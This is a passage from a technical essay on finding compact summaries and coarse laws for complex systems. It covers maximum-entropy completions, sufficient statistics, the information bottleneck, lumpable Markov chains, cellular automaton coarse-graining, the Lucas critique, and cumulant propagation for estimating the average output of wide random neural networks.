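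The first term doesn't depend on $a$, so the leak is smallest when $\sum_i \ln m_a(x_i)$ is largest. That sum is the log-likelihood. For a coin that shows 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is $7\ln a + 3\ln(1-a)$, which is largest at $a = 0.7$. (For continuous data the first term is infinite, but it is the same for every $a$, so statisticians drop it.)

If the completion is normal, the best summary is the mean and variance of the observations. For the two-valued neuron, maximum likelihood therefore gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the question about size still leaks 0.48 nats. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the usual method, thus amounts to choosing a query, often not the one people care about. Millidge suggests that machine-learning researchers work out which queries they want a system to answer and train it on many of them at once.

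### Completions that are hard to find, or not unique

Some completions are easy to compute. Suppose there are 100 neurons, each either on or off. If the summary records only how often each neuron is on, the completion treats them as independent. If it also records how often each pair is on together, $Z$ is a sum over all $2^{100}$ patterns, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and no fast way is known to calculate such sums exactly in general. Researchers can approximate these sums, but the approximation error then mixes with the leak. Millidge expects computing the completion to be the main bottleneck in many cases.

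Other summaries have no completion. Suppose we require a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an average $x^3$ of 1. We can start from a normal distribution and move a tiny amount of probability very far to the right, which raises the average of $x^3$ while barely changing anything else. The further we move it, the less we have to move and the closer the entropy gets to the normal distribution's. It never reaches that value, so no distribution that meets the requirements has the highest entropy.

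For continuous variables, the completion also depends on the coordinates. Suppose we know only that the size $w$ of some weight is between 0 and 1. The completion spreads the probability evenly, so $w$ is below 1/2 with probability 1/2. But we could have recorded $w^2$ instead, which is also between 0 and 1. Spreading the probability evenly over $w^2$ gives a 1/4 chance that $w^2$ is below 1/4, which happens exactly when $w$ is below 1/2.

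Rotating or rescaling the coordinates does no harm, because it shifts every distribution's entropy by the same amount. The rotated layers that cause trouble for natural latents are therefore not a problem here, but nonlinear changes of coordinates are. The usual remedy is to choose a reference distribution and find the distribution closest to it that fits the summary. This gives the same result in any coordinates, but someone has to choose the reference. Physicists have a good reason to start from positions and momenta, since the motion of the molecules preserves volume in those coordinates. There is no comparable reason to prefer one set of coordinates for a network's activations.

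### Sufficient statistics

A *statistic* is anything we can compute from data. If the data come from a distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta$, a statistic is *sufficient* for $\theta$ when the rest of the data gives no further information about $\theta$. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the flips is irrelevant.

The entire sample is always a sufficient statistic, as Gayen and Kumar point out in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022). Millidge equates maximum-entropy distributions with exponential families and writes that sufficient statistics can exist only for them, which is too strong. Even a small sufficient statistic can exist outside the exponential families. For example, the uniform distributions between 0 and an unknown $\theta$ are not an exponential family. Suppose we draw numbers from one of them and the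 largest is 8.3. The others are then spread evenly between 0 and 8.3, whatever $\theta$ is, so the largest number is sufficient however many we draw.

The remark is based on the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which has more conditions. The theorem concerns independent draws from one distribution, in a family where the range of possible values does not depend on $\theta$. Under some further regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the sample grows exists if and only if the family is exponential. The theorem does not cover the uniform example because the range there depends on $\theta$. The condition on the range is easy to forget. Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* left it out, and a reader supplied the uniform example. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys's classic book on probability left it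 out too.

The theorem also needs some kind of smoothness assumption. Without one, interleaving the digits of a thousand numbers into a single number would count as a one-number summary. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) explains that Pitman and Koopman assumed the probability densities were differentiable.

Whether a statistic is sufficient can depend on how we use it. Gayen and Kumar discuss a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal, whose centre and width are unknown. Estimating them by maximum likelihood requires the entire sample, but a method that replaces the likelihood with another function of the data needs only the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares.

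*Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* extends the theorem to variables that influence each other. If each variable interacts directly with at most $k$ others and a summary of $D$ numbers is sufficient, then at most $k^2 D$ variables can depart from the exponential form. For a circuit of simple logic gates, $k$ is 6, so there are at most 36 exceptions per summary number. Wentworth concludes that most abstractions should have roughly this form. But the theorem gives no reason to expect it in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, each connected to every neuron in the next layer. Each neuron there has about 3,000 neighbours, counting the neurons before it, those after it and those that share its outputs. That allows 9 million exceptions per summary number, while a hundred such layers contain only 100,000 neurons.

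### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, found a way to choose a summary without any completion. They start from a detailed variable $X$ and a variable $Y$ that they want to predict, and look for a summary $T$ of $X$ that is as small as possible but keeps as much information about $Y$ as possible. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The best summary minimises

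$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much detail about $X$ is worth keeping for each bit of information about $Y$. At $\beta = 0$, the best summary treats all states as the same.

Suppose a spam filter receives four kinds of message equally often and marks them as spam with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Recording the kind of message takes 2 bits and provides 0.405 bits of information about the filter's decision. If we merge the two kinds it usually marks as spam, and merge the other two, the summary takes 1 bit and still provides 0.390 bits. Keeping the four kinds separate is better than merging them only if $\beta$ is above about 70.

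To answer a query from the summary, Tishby and colleagues average the true answers over all the states with the same summary, weighted by how often those states occur:

$$p(y \mid t) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid t).$$

For the messages that the filter usually marks as spam, the answer is 0.85. The best summary assigns a state $x$ to the value $t$ with probability proportional to $p(t)\exp\big(-\beta D_{KL}[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)]\big)$, so states with similar answers tend to share a value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence follows from the objective here, whereas in Millidge's procedure it is a choice.

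For the two-valued neuron, let $Y$ be whether the input's size is above 0.5. This is true for every input, so $Y$ is certain even given an empty summary. The mean and variance leaked 0.48 nats about $Y$ because the completion put probability on inputs that never occur.

The drawback is that Tishby and colleagues assume the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is already known, so somebody must put the query to the real system over its usual range of inputs, repeat this for each new query, and start again if the inputs change. Training Millidge's shortcut on the system's real answers would bring the same benefit and require the same measurements. For a neural network this is often practical, since anyone with the file can run it, and for common behaviour measured answers seem better than assumed ones. But a thousand test drives will probably not include an event that happens once in a million,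 and then a completion or some other assumption has to supply the answer.

### Use on real networks

Millidge's paper contains no experiments and leaves open whether minimising the leak produces useful summaries in practice. Researchers have applied the information bottleneck to real networks, but mostly to study how a network summarises its inputs rather than to summarise the network itself.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the open language model OLMo2 7B through training. They took $X$ to be the text before a given point, $Y$ the text after it, and $T$ the model's activations. Information is hard to estimate when each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so they compared the direction of each list with a set of random directions and recorded which ones it was close to. Early in training, the activations gained information about the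 text to come. Later, the activations lost information about the text already read, and the ratio $I(T;Y)/I(T;X)$ moved towards 1, which the researchers interpret as nearly optimal compression. Across six families of open models, a higher ratio correlated with better scores on six benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the ratio tracks something useful, but weaker evidence that the compression is close to optimal. Most passages of text occur only once, so for most results Conklin and colleagues replaced the text on each side with a single *token* (a word or piece of a word). The ratio cannot exceed 1 if $X$ is everything the model has read, but it can if $X$ is a single token, because the activations can contain information about the next token that came from earlier in the text. Researchers also disagree about how general the compression is. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work in which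 it depended on the function the neurons used, and other work in which networks did well on new data without compression.

According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), a model's activations can lose information that matters for its prediction and retain information that does not, and even late layers contain a great deal of detail. A summary based only on what the model should need could therefore miss much of what the activations contain.

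Researchers can also build the bottleneck into the network. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains transformers that process images in small patches, and penalizes them for passing information between patches. Gradually allowing more information through shows which connections become active first. This makes the flow of information easier to describe, but the description applies to a network trained with that penalty, and an ordinary network trained on the same images may work differently.

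## Coarse laws for systems that change over time

A summary is *closed* if its present value predicts its next value as well as the full details would, so we can keep predicting it without going back to the details. For example, the temperatures of a cup of coffee and the room are enough to predict how warm the coffee will be in ten minutes. The average age of the passengers on a bus is not closed, because the average after the next stop depends on who gets off.

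### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Here is one with three states:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| from B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| from C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A and B behave differently, but each leads to C with probability 0.2. If we merge them into a single state M, we get a two-state chain that moves from M to C with probability 0.2 and from C to M with probability 0.4. This chain is exact for every question about M and C. For example, the original and merged chains both spend a third of their time in C in the long run.

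Mathematicians call a chain *lumpable* if merging its states in a given way always leaves a Markov chain, wherever the original chain starts. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote the exact condition from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell. For any two groups of states, every state in the first group must have the same total probability of moving into the second. In matrix form, let $P$ be the table above, let $V$ add up the probabilities within each group, and let $U$ average over the members of each group. The chain is lumpable if and only if

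$$VUPV = PV.$$

The right-hand side lists each state's probability of moving into each group. The left-hand side replaces each state's probabilities with the averages over its own group, which changes nothing if the states in each group already have the same probabilities.

If we change B's row to 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, the probability of moving from M to C is 0.2 when the hidden state is A and 0.6 when it is B, so knowing only that the system is in M doesn't determine it. The long-run average is 0.425, and we could build a two-state chain with that number. But when the original chain has just left C, it is three times as likely to be in B as in A, so its probability of going straight back is 0.5. If it stays in M for one more step, the probability drops to 0.38. The merged system's next move therefore depends on its earlier states as well as its current one, and the two-state chain leaves out that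 dependence.

A merged chain can also fit the data perfectly and still not be closed. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four states. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and all four states are equally likely at the start, the merged chain is indistinguishable from a series of fair coin tosses. Yet anyone who can see the full state knows the result of the next toss in advance, because states 1 and 3 always lead to the first group and states 2 and 4 always lead to the second.

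### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which a summary can be self-contained. Let $X$ be the detailed state and $Z$ the summary. The summary is *informationally closed* if

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z),$$

so that the details add nothing to a forecast of the summary. This is looser than lumpability because the forecast may use the summary's whole past. The position of a puck sliding on smooth ice doesn't predict its next position, for example, but its last two positions do, since they reveal its speed.

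We can sort a summary's past histories into classes, putting two in the same class if they give the same forecast of the summary's future. We can sort the system's detailed histories by the same rule. The summary is *causally closed* if the two sets of classes match one to one, which means that it already includes every detail that affects its future.

Each level has a simplest machine that reproduces its behaviour, and that machine's states are classes of this kind. *Computational closure* requires that we can get the summary's machine by merging states of the full system's machine.

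Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the summary depends only on the system's present state, either one implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, and they use the four-state chain as a counterexample. Its summary behaves like a coin toss, so the machine that describes it needs only one state. Merging all the states of the detailed system's machine always gives a one-state machine, so the summary is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because the details still improve the forecast.

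The equivalence is not very surprising, because causal closure is defined in terms of prediction. According to the paper, causal closure guarantees anything about interventions only if $X$ includes everything that matters. Otherwise, a causally closed summary is just one that forecasts as well as the available data allow.

Closure doesn't make a summary interesting either. A part of a system that is pure noise is closed, because nothing predicts it. Any conserved quantity is also closed, and so is the summary that lumps all the states together, which Shalizi and Moore noted is a risk-free way to predict. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat summaries as equivalent when they have the same machine, which puts pure noise in the same class as a constant.

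### A gas and a memory network

The Ehrenfest model of a gas has $n$ molecules in two connected chambers. At each step we pick a molecule at random and, with probability $q$, move it to the other chamber. The summary $z$ is the number of molecules in the left chamber. It falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are in the left chamber, not on which ones, so $z$ is closed. With 40 molecules, the full description has about a trillion possible states and the summary has 41.

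The average also follows a simple law. At each step, the distance between the expected value of $z$ and an even split is multiplied by $1 - 2q/n$, which is 0.95 for 40 molecules and $q = 1$. These laws hold because the molecules are interchangeable. If half the molecules moved less readily than the others, the total count would no longer be closed, and we would have to count the two kinds separately.

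A neural network can have an exactly closed summary too. In a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1). To store $m$ patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$ in $n$ neurons, one sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to $\frac1n\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$. Rosas and colleagues summarise the network by its overlap with each pattern,

$$Z^\mu = \frac1n \sum_i p_i^\mu X_i,$$

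which is 1 when the neurons match the pattern exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated to it. Substituting the weights into the total input to neuron $j$ gives $\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$. The overlaps therefore determine every neuron's probability of being on at the next step, and so they also determine the probabilities of the next overlaps. A network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns has a million weights, but five numbers are enough to follow its recall of a memory.

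This summary is also faithful, because if we flip some neurons without changing the five overlaps, the forecast for the next step stays exactly the same. But this result depends on the formula for the weights, which builds them from the patterns, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. Rosas and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the machines it requires can be very large and hard to estimate.

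### Cellular automata

A *cellular automaton* is a row (or grid) of cells that all follow the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them and suggested that many of the complicated ones are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to run about a million steps.

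Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, asked whether such systems have simpler coarse laws. They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and choose a function $P$ that turns each block into one coarse cell. They then look for a coarse rule $B$ that makes two calculations agree for every starting row. One runs the original rule $A$ for $N$ steps and summarises the result. The other summarises the starting row and runs $B$ for one step:

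$$P(A^N(\text{row})) = B(P(\text{row})).$$

Rule 128 is an easy example. It makes a cell 1 only if the cell and both its neighbours are 1. We can group the cells into blocks of two and call a block 1 only if both its cells are 1. For both cells to be 1 after two steps, all six cells in the block and its two neighbouring blocks must be 1 now. The blocks therefore also follow Rule 128, with one step for every two steps of the cells.

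The same idea works for Rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. If we take blocks of three cells and record only whether all three are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128 exactly. Replacing one block that isn't all 1s with another can alter the detailed pattern without limit in space or time, but not the coarse one. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. If we record only the number of cars in each pair of cells, the counts follow an exact rule with three values, 0, 1 and 2, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

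Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse laws in two ways. In one, they tried every two-valued summary for blocks of up to four cells (65,534 functions for four cells). In the other, they began by merging only two kinds of block, then merged more whenever the equation required it, until the equation held or all blocks had been merged into one state. They found coarse laws for 240 of the 256 rules. The remaining 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants produced by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both.

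Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for two-valued summaries to blocks of seven cells. Trying every function at a millisecond each would have taken about 10²⁸ years. Their program ran on a laptop because it abandons a partly built function as soon as it violates the equation. It found 56 new pairs in which one rule coarsens to the other, all with blocks of five or six cells. It found no coarse law for any of the 16 rules that earlier searches had failed to coarsen. Song and Grochow leave open how to prove that a rule has no coarse law at any block size.

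### Predicting a system that is unpredictable in detail

Rule 110 is the hardest test among the 256 because it can perform any computation a computer can. No general method can therefore answer every question about its long-run behaviour, such as whether a given starting row will ever die out. Israeli and Goldenfeld still found coarse laws for it, but these are less impressive than they sound.

One kind of reduction discards very little. With blocks of six, it merges two of the 64 possible blocks, leaving 63 values, and with blocks of 12, it removes 1,131 of the 4,096 values. The other kind discards nearly everything. In Rule 110, for example, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we record only whether a block of five reads 01010, the answer is "no" everywhere after one coarse step and stays so forever. This law is correct, and it describes a system whose long-term behavior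 is undecidable, but it is almost useless. Many of the 240 successes include reductions of this sort.

A better example is a 14-state automaton that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a four-state automaton whose cells never change. The four states track three kinds of lasting structure in the original. The reduction was easier because the original's designers had left parts of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in with instructions to copy the present value.

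Their shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, contains an even simpler argument. In its example, each cell has a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is as unpredictable as Rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

So a system with irreducible details can still have a predictable summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse laws are available, and that we can choose among them. But there may be no coarse law for the question we care about. In the letters-and-digits example, a question about the letters is still just as hard to answer.

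They also suspect that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse law if the blocks are large enough. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules reduce to a two-valued rule. Among four-valued automata chosen at random, only about one in 16 million does. The blocks reduce far more often because their large rule table follows entirely from a very short one. But the evidence for the general claim is numerical, and part of it counts patterns that can never recur, like 01010.

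### Learning an approximate law

Large systems rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly. Millidge suggests learning a summary together with a rule for updating it. Training compares the summary the rule predicts with the summary of the system's real next state, so it doesn't require filling in the details the summary leaves out at each step.

This comparison is not enough on its own, because both sides of it come from the summary. A summary that always equals 7 predicts itself perfectly, so the score Millidge proposes is zero for it whatever the queries are. Millidge notes that the main difficulty is learning the function that computes the summary, and suggests fitting it to known examples. Another remedy is to keep checking some answers against the real system, as the static leak measure does.

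The effect of a small error at each step depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies existing errors. Suppose the update rule is off by 0.01 each time. If the system shrinks existing errors by 5% per step, as the Ehrenfest gas does on average, the total error never exceeds 0.2. If it magnifies them by 10% per step, the total is about 1,400 after a hundred steps. A test that predicts only one step ahead would show the same error of 0.01 in both cases.

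### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation between economic aggregates can stop holding when a government bases a new policy on it. The relation reflects how people behave under the existing policy, and the new policy gives them reason to behave differently.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In a toy model, unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the data fit a straight line, with unemployment equal to 6% minus half the inflation rate. A government that relies on this line might raise inflation to 6%, hoping to lower unemployment to 3%. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

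The merged Markov chain has the same weakness. In the version with B's altered row, the two-state model uses the average probability of moving from M to C, 0.425, and correctly gives 52% as the share of time spent in C. If a policy then sends everything that leaves C to A, C's row becomes 0.4, 0, 0.6. The two-state model cannot represent this change, because the total probability of leaving C is still 0.4, so it still predicts 52%. But the policy changes the mixture of A and B inside M, which lowers the probability of moving from M to C to 0.31 and the real share to 44%. In the original, lumpable chain, the same policy would have left the share in C at exactly one third.

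Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is sound advice if one can find such things, but testing whether a given quantity stays fixed requires data from more than one policy.

Merging variables can make even the meaning of an intervention unclear. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2023) describes an economist who combines consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into gross domestic product, and then asks how raising it would affect average income. In another example, a scientist replaces the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal with its total calories, counting 4, 9 and 4 calories per gram. Fifty grams of carbohydrate and fifty grams of protein both provide 200 calories. If they affect body weight differently, "set the calories to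 200" has no single effect, just as "put the chain in M" has none when A and B lead to C with different probabilities.

Xia and Bareinboim want to learn the high-level model from data even when the low-level one is unknown. They train neural networks to match the available data while respecting an assumed diagram of which variables affect which. The assumptions are necessary because observational data generally do not determine the effects of interventions.

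### Replacing a simulator with something faster

An *agent-based model* simulates a society person by person. Researchers usually want only totals from it, so a small model of the totals could save a great deal of computing. Rosas and colleagues discuss a model in which each refugee decides whether to leave a place, and where to go, with probabilities that depend on the places and the routes between them. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each place is closed, and one can simulate these numbers directly. The amount of computing then depends mainly on the number of places rather than the number of people.

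That result relies on people in the same place behaving alike. If families travelled together, or if people who had already moved once were more likely to move again, the number of people in each place would no longer be enough.

When no exact law exists, researchers can train a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the simulator but takes less compute to run. The Lucas critique suggests that a surrogate used to choose policies must do more than imitate ordinary runs. Joel Dyer and colleagues tested this in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024). They intervened on a simulator, an agent-based model, and trained surrogates on the resulting runs, scoring them on whether each intervention had the corresponding effect in the surrogate. Surrogates trained only on ordinary runs could mispredict the effects of interventions and lead to worse policy choices, while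 those trained on interventions stayed close to the simulator. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers the chosen range of interventions, so the surrogate could still be wrong about a policy outside that range.

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2024), start from a single outcome they want to explain. They run a simulation many times, shifting its variables by random amounts, and learn a few combined causes that account for how the outcome responds. They demonstrate the method on toy and mechanical systems. The summary stays small because it covers only one outcome, so explaining a different outcome requires a new summary.

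Simulators and neural networks are ideal for this work in one respect, because researchers can intervene on them as often as their resources allow, which they can't do with an economy.

### Finite-state machines extracted from networks

A *recurrent* neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of activations from each step to the next. Researchers have long tried to replace such networks with *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each symbol. A simple method is to run the network on many sequences, group similar lists of activations, and treat each group as a state. The machine is exact if it meets the lumpability condition without the probabilities, meaning that any two lists in a group give the same output and, for each possible next symbol, lead to the same group.

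A machine can pass many tests and then fail on a longer input. Suppose a network stores a single number $h$, which starts at 0. The symbol "a" sets $h$ to 1, the symbol "b" multiplies it by 0.9, and the network outputs "seen" when $h$ is above 0.5 and "not seen" otherwise. A two-state machine that switches permanently to "seen" after the first "a" agrees with the network on every sequence of up to seven symbols. But after an "a" and seven "b"s, $h$ is 0.48 and the network outputs "not seen". The machine fails because the group of values above 0.5 is not closed: a "b" keeps 1 in the group but takes 0.53 out of it. An exact machine needs eight states, to count from zero to seven "b"s since the last "a".

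If a "b" instead replaced $h$ by $2h - 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, values above 0.5 would move towards 1 and values below 0.5 towards 0. The two-state machine would then be exact for sequences of any length. Networks that push their activations towards a few fixed values are therefore much easier to describe this way.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), used a more systematic method. Their algorithm runs the network on chosen strings, builds a machine that fits the network's classifications, and searches for a string on which the two disagree. Each disagreement leads to a better machine or reveals a mistake by the network. One network trained to recognise email addresses made no errors on its test set, but the search found strings that it wrongly accepted.

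Modern language models are harder to describe this way. A model that reads a limited number of tokens is technically a finite-state machine, with one state for each possible text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, so a useful machine has to merge nearly all of these states.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether such merging is justified in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York, where the correct machine is the street map. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The models almost always proposed turns that the map allowed, but they often treated two such routes differently, and forced detours could make them fail much more often. The map was therefore a poor description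 of what the models would do after a detour.

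## Predicting a random network's average output from means and covariances

The layers of a neural network can take the place of time steps. If a summary of the activations is closed from one layer to the next, we can follow it from input to output without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) do this for one query, the network's average output on random inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain layered network described earlier.

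In this set-up, an input is a list of $n$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every layer has $n$ neurons. The weights are also random, with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, so the networks are untrained.

The usual way to estimate the average output is *Monte Carlo sampling*, running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by the number of inputs. An error of about $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

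### Cumulants

Wu and colleagues summarise each layer by the low-order *cumulants* of its activations. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth is the average fourth power of that deviation, minus three times the squared variance. In a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal.

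Groups of neurons also have joint cumulants. The joint cumulant of two neurons is their *covariance*, the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive if they tend to be high together. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The method has a setting $K$, roughly the highest order of cumulant it tracks.

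Cumulants suit neural networks because they are easy to follow through a weighted sum. If two quantities are independent, each cumulant of their sum is the sum of their corresponding cumulants. Cumulants are harder to follow through a ReLU, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of its input.

### Mean propagation

The simplest version, with $K = 1$, tracks the mean $\mu_j$ of each neuron's activation and a single number $v$, the average variance across the layer. At the input, every mean is 0 and $v = 1$. The weighted sum that enters neuron $i$ of the next layer then has mean and variance

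$$m_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j, \qquad s_i^2 = v \sum_j W_{ij}^2 .$$

The formula for the mean is exact. The formula for the variance treats the previous activations as uncorrelated and equally variable.

To get through the ReLU, the method assumes that the weighted sum is normally distributed, which is the maximum-entropy completion of its mean and variance. Let $\phi(t)$ be the standard normal density and $\Phi(t)$ the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. The mean of the ReLU's output, and the mean of its square, are

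$$a_i = m_i\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_i}{s_i}\right) + s_i\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_i}{s_i}\right), \qquad b_i = (m_i^2 + s_i^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_i}{s_i}\right) + m_i s_i\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_i}{s_i}\right).$$

The new mean of neuron $i$ is $a_i$, and the new $v$ is the average of $b_i - a_i^2$ over the layer. We repeat both steps for each layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so the predicted average output is its list of $m_i$.

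The number $v$ is needed because a ReLU's mean output depends on the spread of its input. For a normal input with mean 0, the mean output is 0.399 times the input's standard deviation. An error in the spread at one layer therefore causes an error in the mean at the next.

### Covariance propagation

With $K = 2$, the method tracks the full table of variances and covariances, $\Sigma$. The weights turn it into $W \Sigma W^{\top}$, which means that the covariance of the sums entering neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_{k,l} W_{ik} W_{jl} \Sigma_{kl}$. This step is exact. For the ReLU, the means and variances come from the same formulas as before, now with each neuron's own variance. The covariance of two different neurons gets multiplied by

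$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_i}{s_i}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m_j}{s_j}\right),$$

the product of the probabilities that each neuron is on. A small change in a neuron's input reaches its output only when the neuron is on, so this is a reasonable approximation for weakly related neurons.

This approximation is the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a random network of width $n$, the correlation between two neurons in a layer is typically on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/16 at width 256. At that correlation, the next term changes the covariance by only about 2% if both sums have mean 0.

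The shortcut fails for a neuron paired with itself. If the sum entering the neuron has mean 0 and variance 1, the output's variance is 0.341, but the shortcut gives 0.25. The method therefore computes variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and its counterparts at other values of $K$, including the number $v$, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

For $K = 3$ and above, a maximum-entropy completion may not exist. The method avoids this problem by expanding the ReLU in a series of polynomials and calculating the required averages from the cumulants, without constructing a full distribution.

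### A network with two inputs

A very small network shows where the errors come from. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal numbers, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2).$$

The sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each hidden neuron therefore has mean $0.399 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.564$ and variance $1 - 0.564^2 = 0.682$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1.363. So far everything is exact. If we assume that the difference is normal, the average output is $0.399 \times \sqrt{1.363} = 0.466$. Mean propagation and covariance propagation both give this answer because the two hidden neurons happen to be independent with equal variances.

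To find the true average, we can divide the inputs into four equally likely regions:

| Region | Neurons that are on | $h_1 - h_2$ | Contribution to the average of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > \lvert x_2\rvert$ | both | $2x_2$ | 0.117 |
| $x_2 > \lvert x_1\rvert$ | $h_1$ only | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.282 |
| $x_2 < -\lvert x_1\rvert$ | $h_2$ only | $x_2 - x_1$ | 0 |
| $x_1 < -\lvert x_2\rvert$ | neither | 0 | 0 |

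The true average is 0.399, so the estimate is about 17% too high. The mean and variance of $h_1 - h_2$ were right, but the difference is not normally distributed. It equals exactly 0 for a quarter of all inputs, and a normal distribution gives that value a probability of zero.

The third cumulant of $h_1 - h_2$ is zero by symmetry, but the fourth is 2.24. Including the first correction for it lowers the estimate to 0.442, which removes about a third of the error.

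### Why width shrinks the error

Suppose we make 100 copies of the hidden layer, each with its own pair of inputs. We add up the 100 differences and divide by 10, which keeps the variance at 1.363. The fourth cumulant of the result is $100 \times 2.24 / 10^4$, or 0.022. The normal assumption still gives an average output of 0.466, but the true average is now within about 0.0002 of that. The sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, as it was for the earlier neuron with 100 independent inputs.

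The neurons in a real layer share their inputs, so they are not independent. Wu and colleagues prove that random weights keep the dependence weak enough for the same thing to happen. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Making a network four times as wide therefore halves the typical error of mean propagation and quarters that of covariance propagation.

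Width does not improve the estimate if a few connections dominate. If a neuron depends almost entirely on two of the million neurons in the previous layer, the estimate will be as poor as in the two-input network. Random weights of equal variance almost never produce this kind of dependence, but training might.

### One network, or the average over all networks

The average in the query is over inputs, with the weights fixed. If we also averaged over the random weights, every output would average to zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. A particular network has its own nonzero averages, and we need its weights to find them. Physicists call an average *quenched* if the random parts of the system are held fixed, and *annealed* if it is taken over those parts as well.

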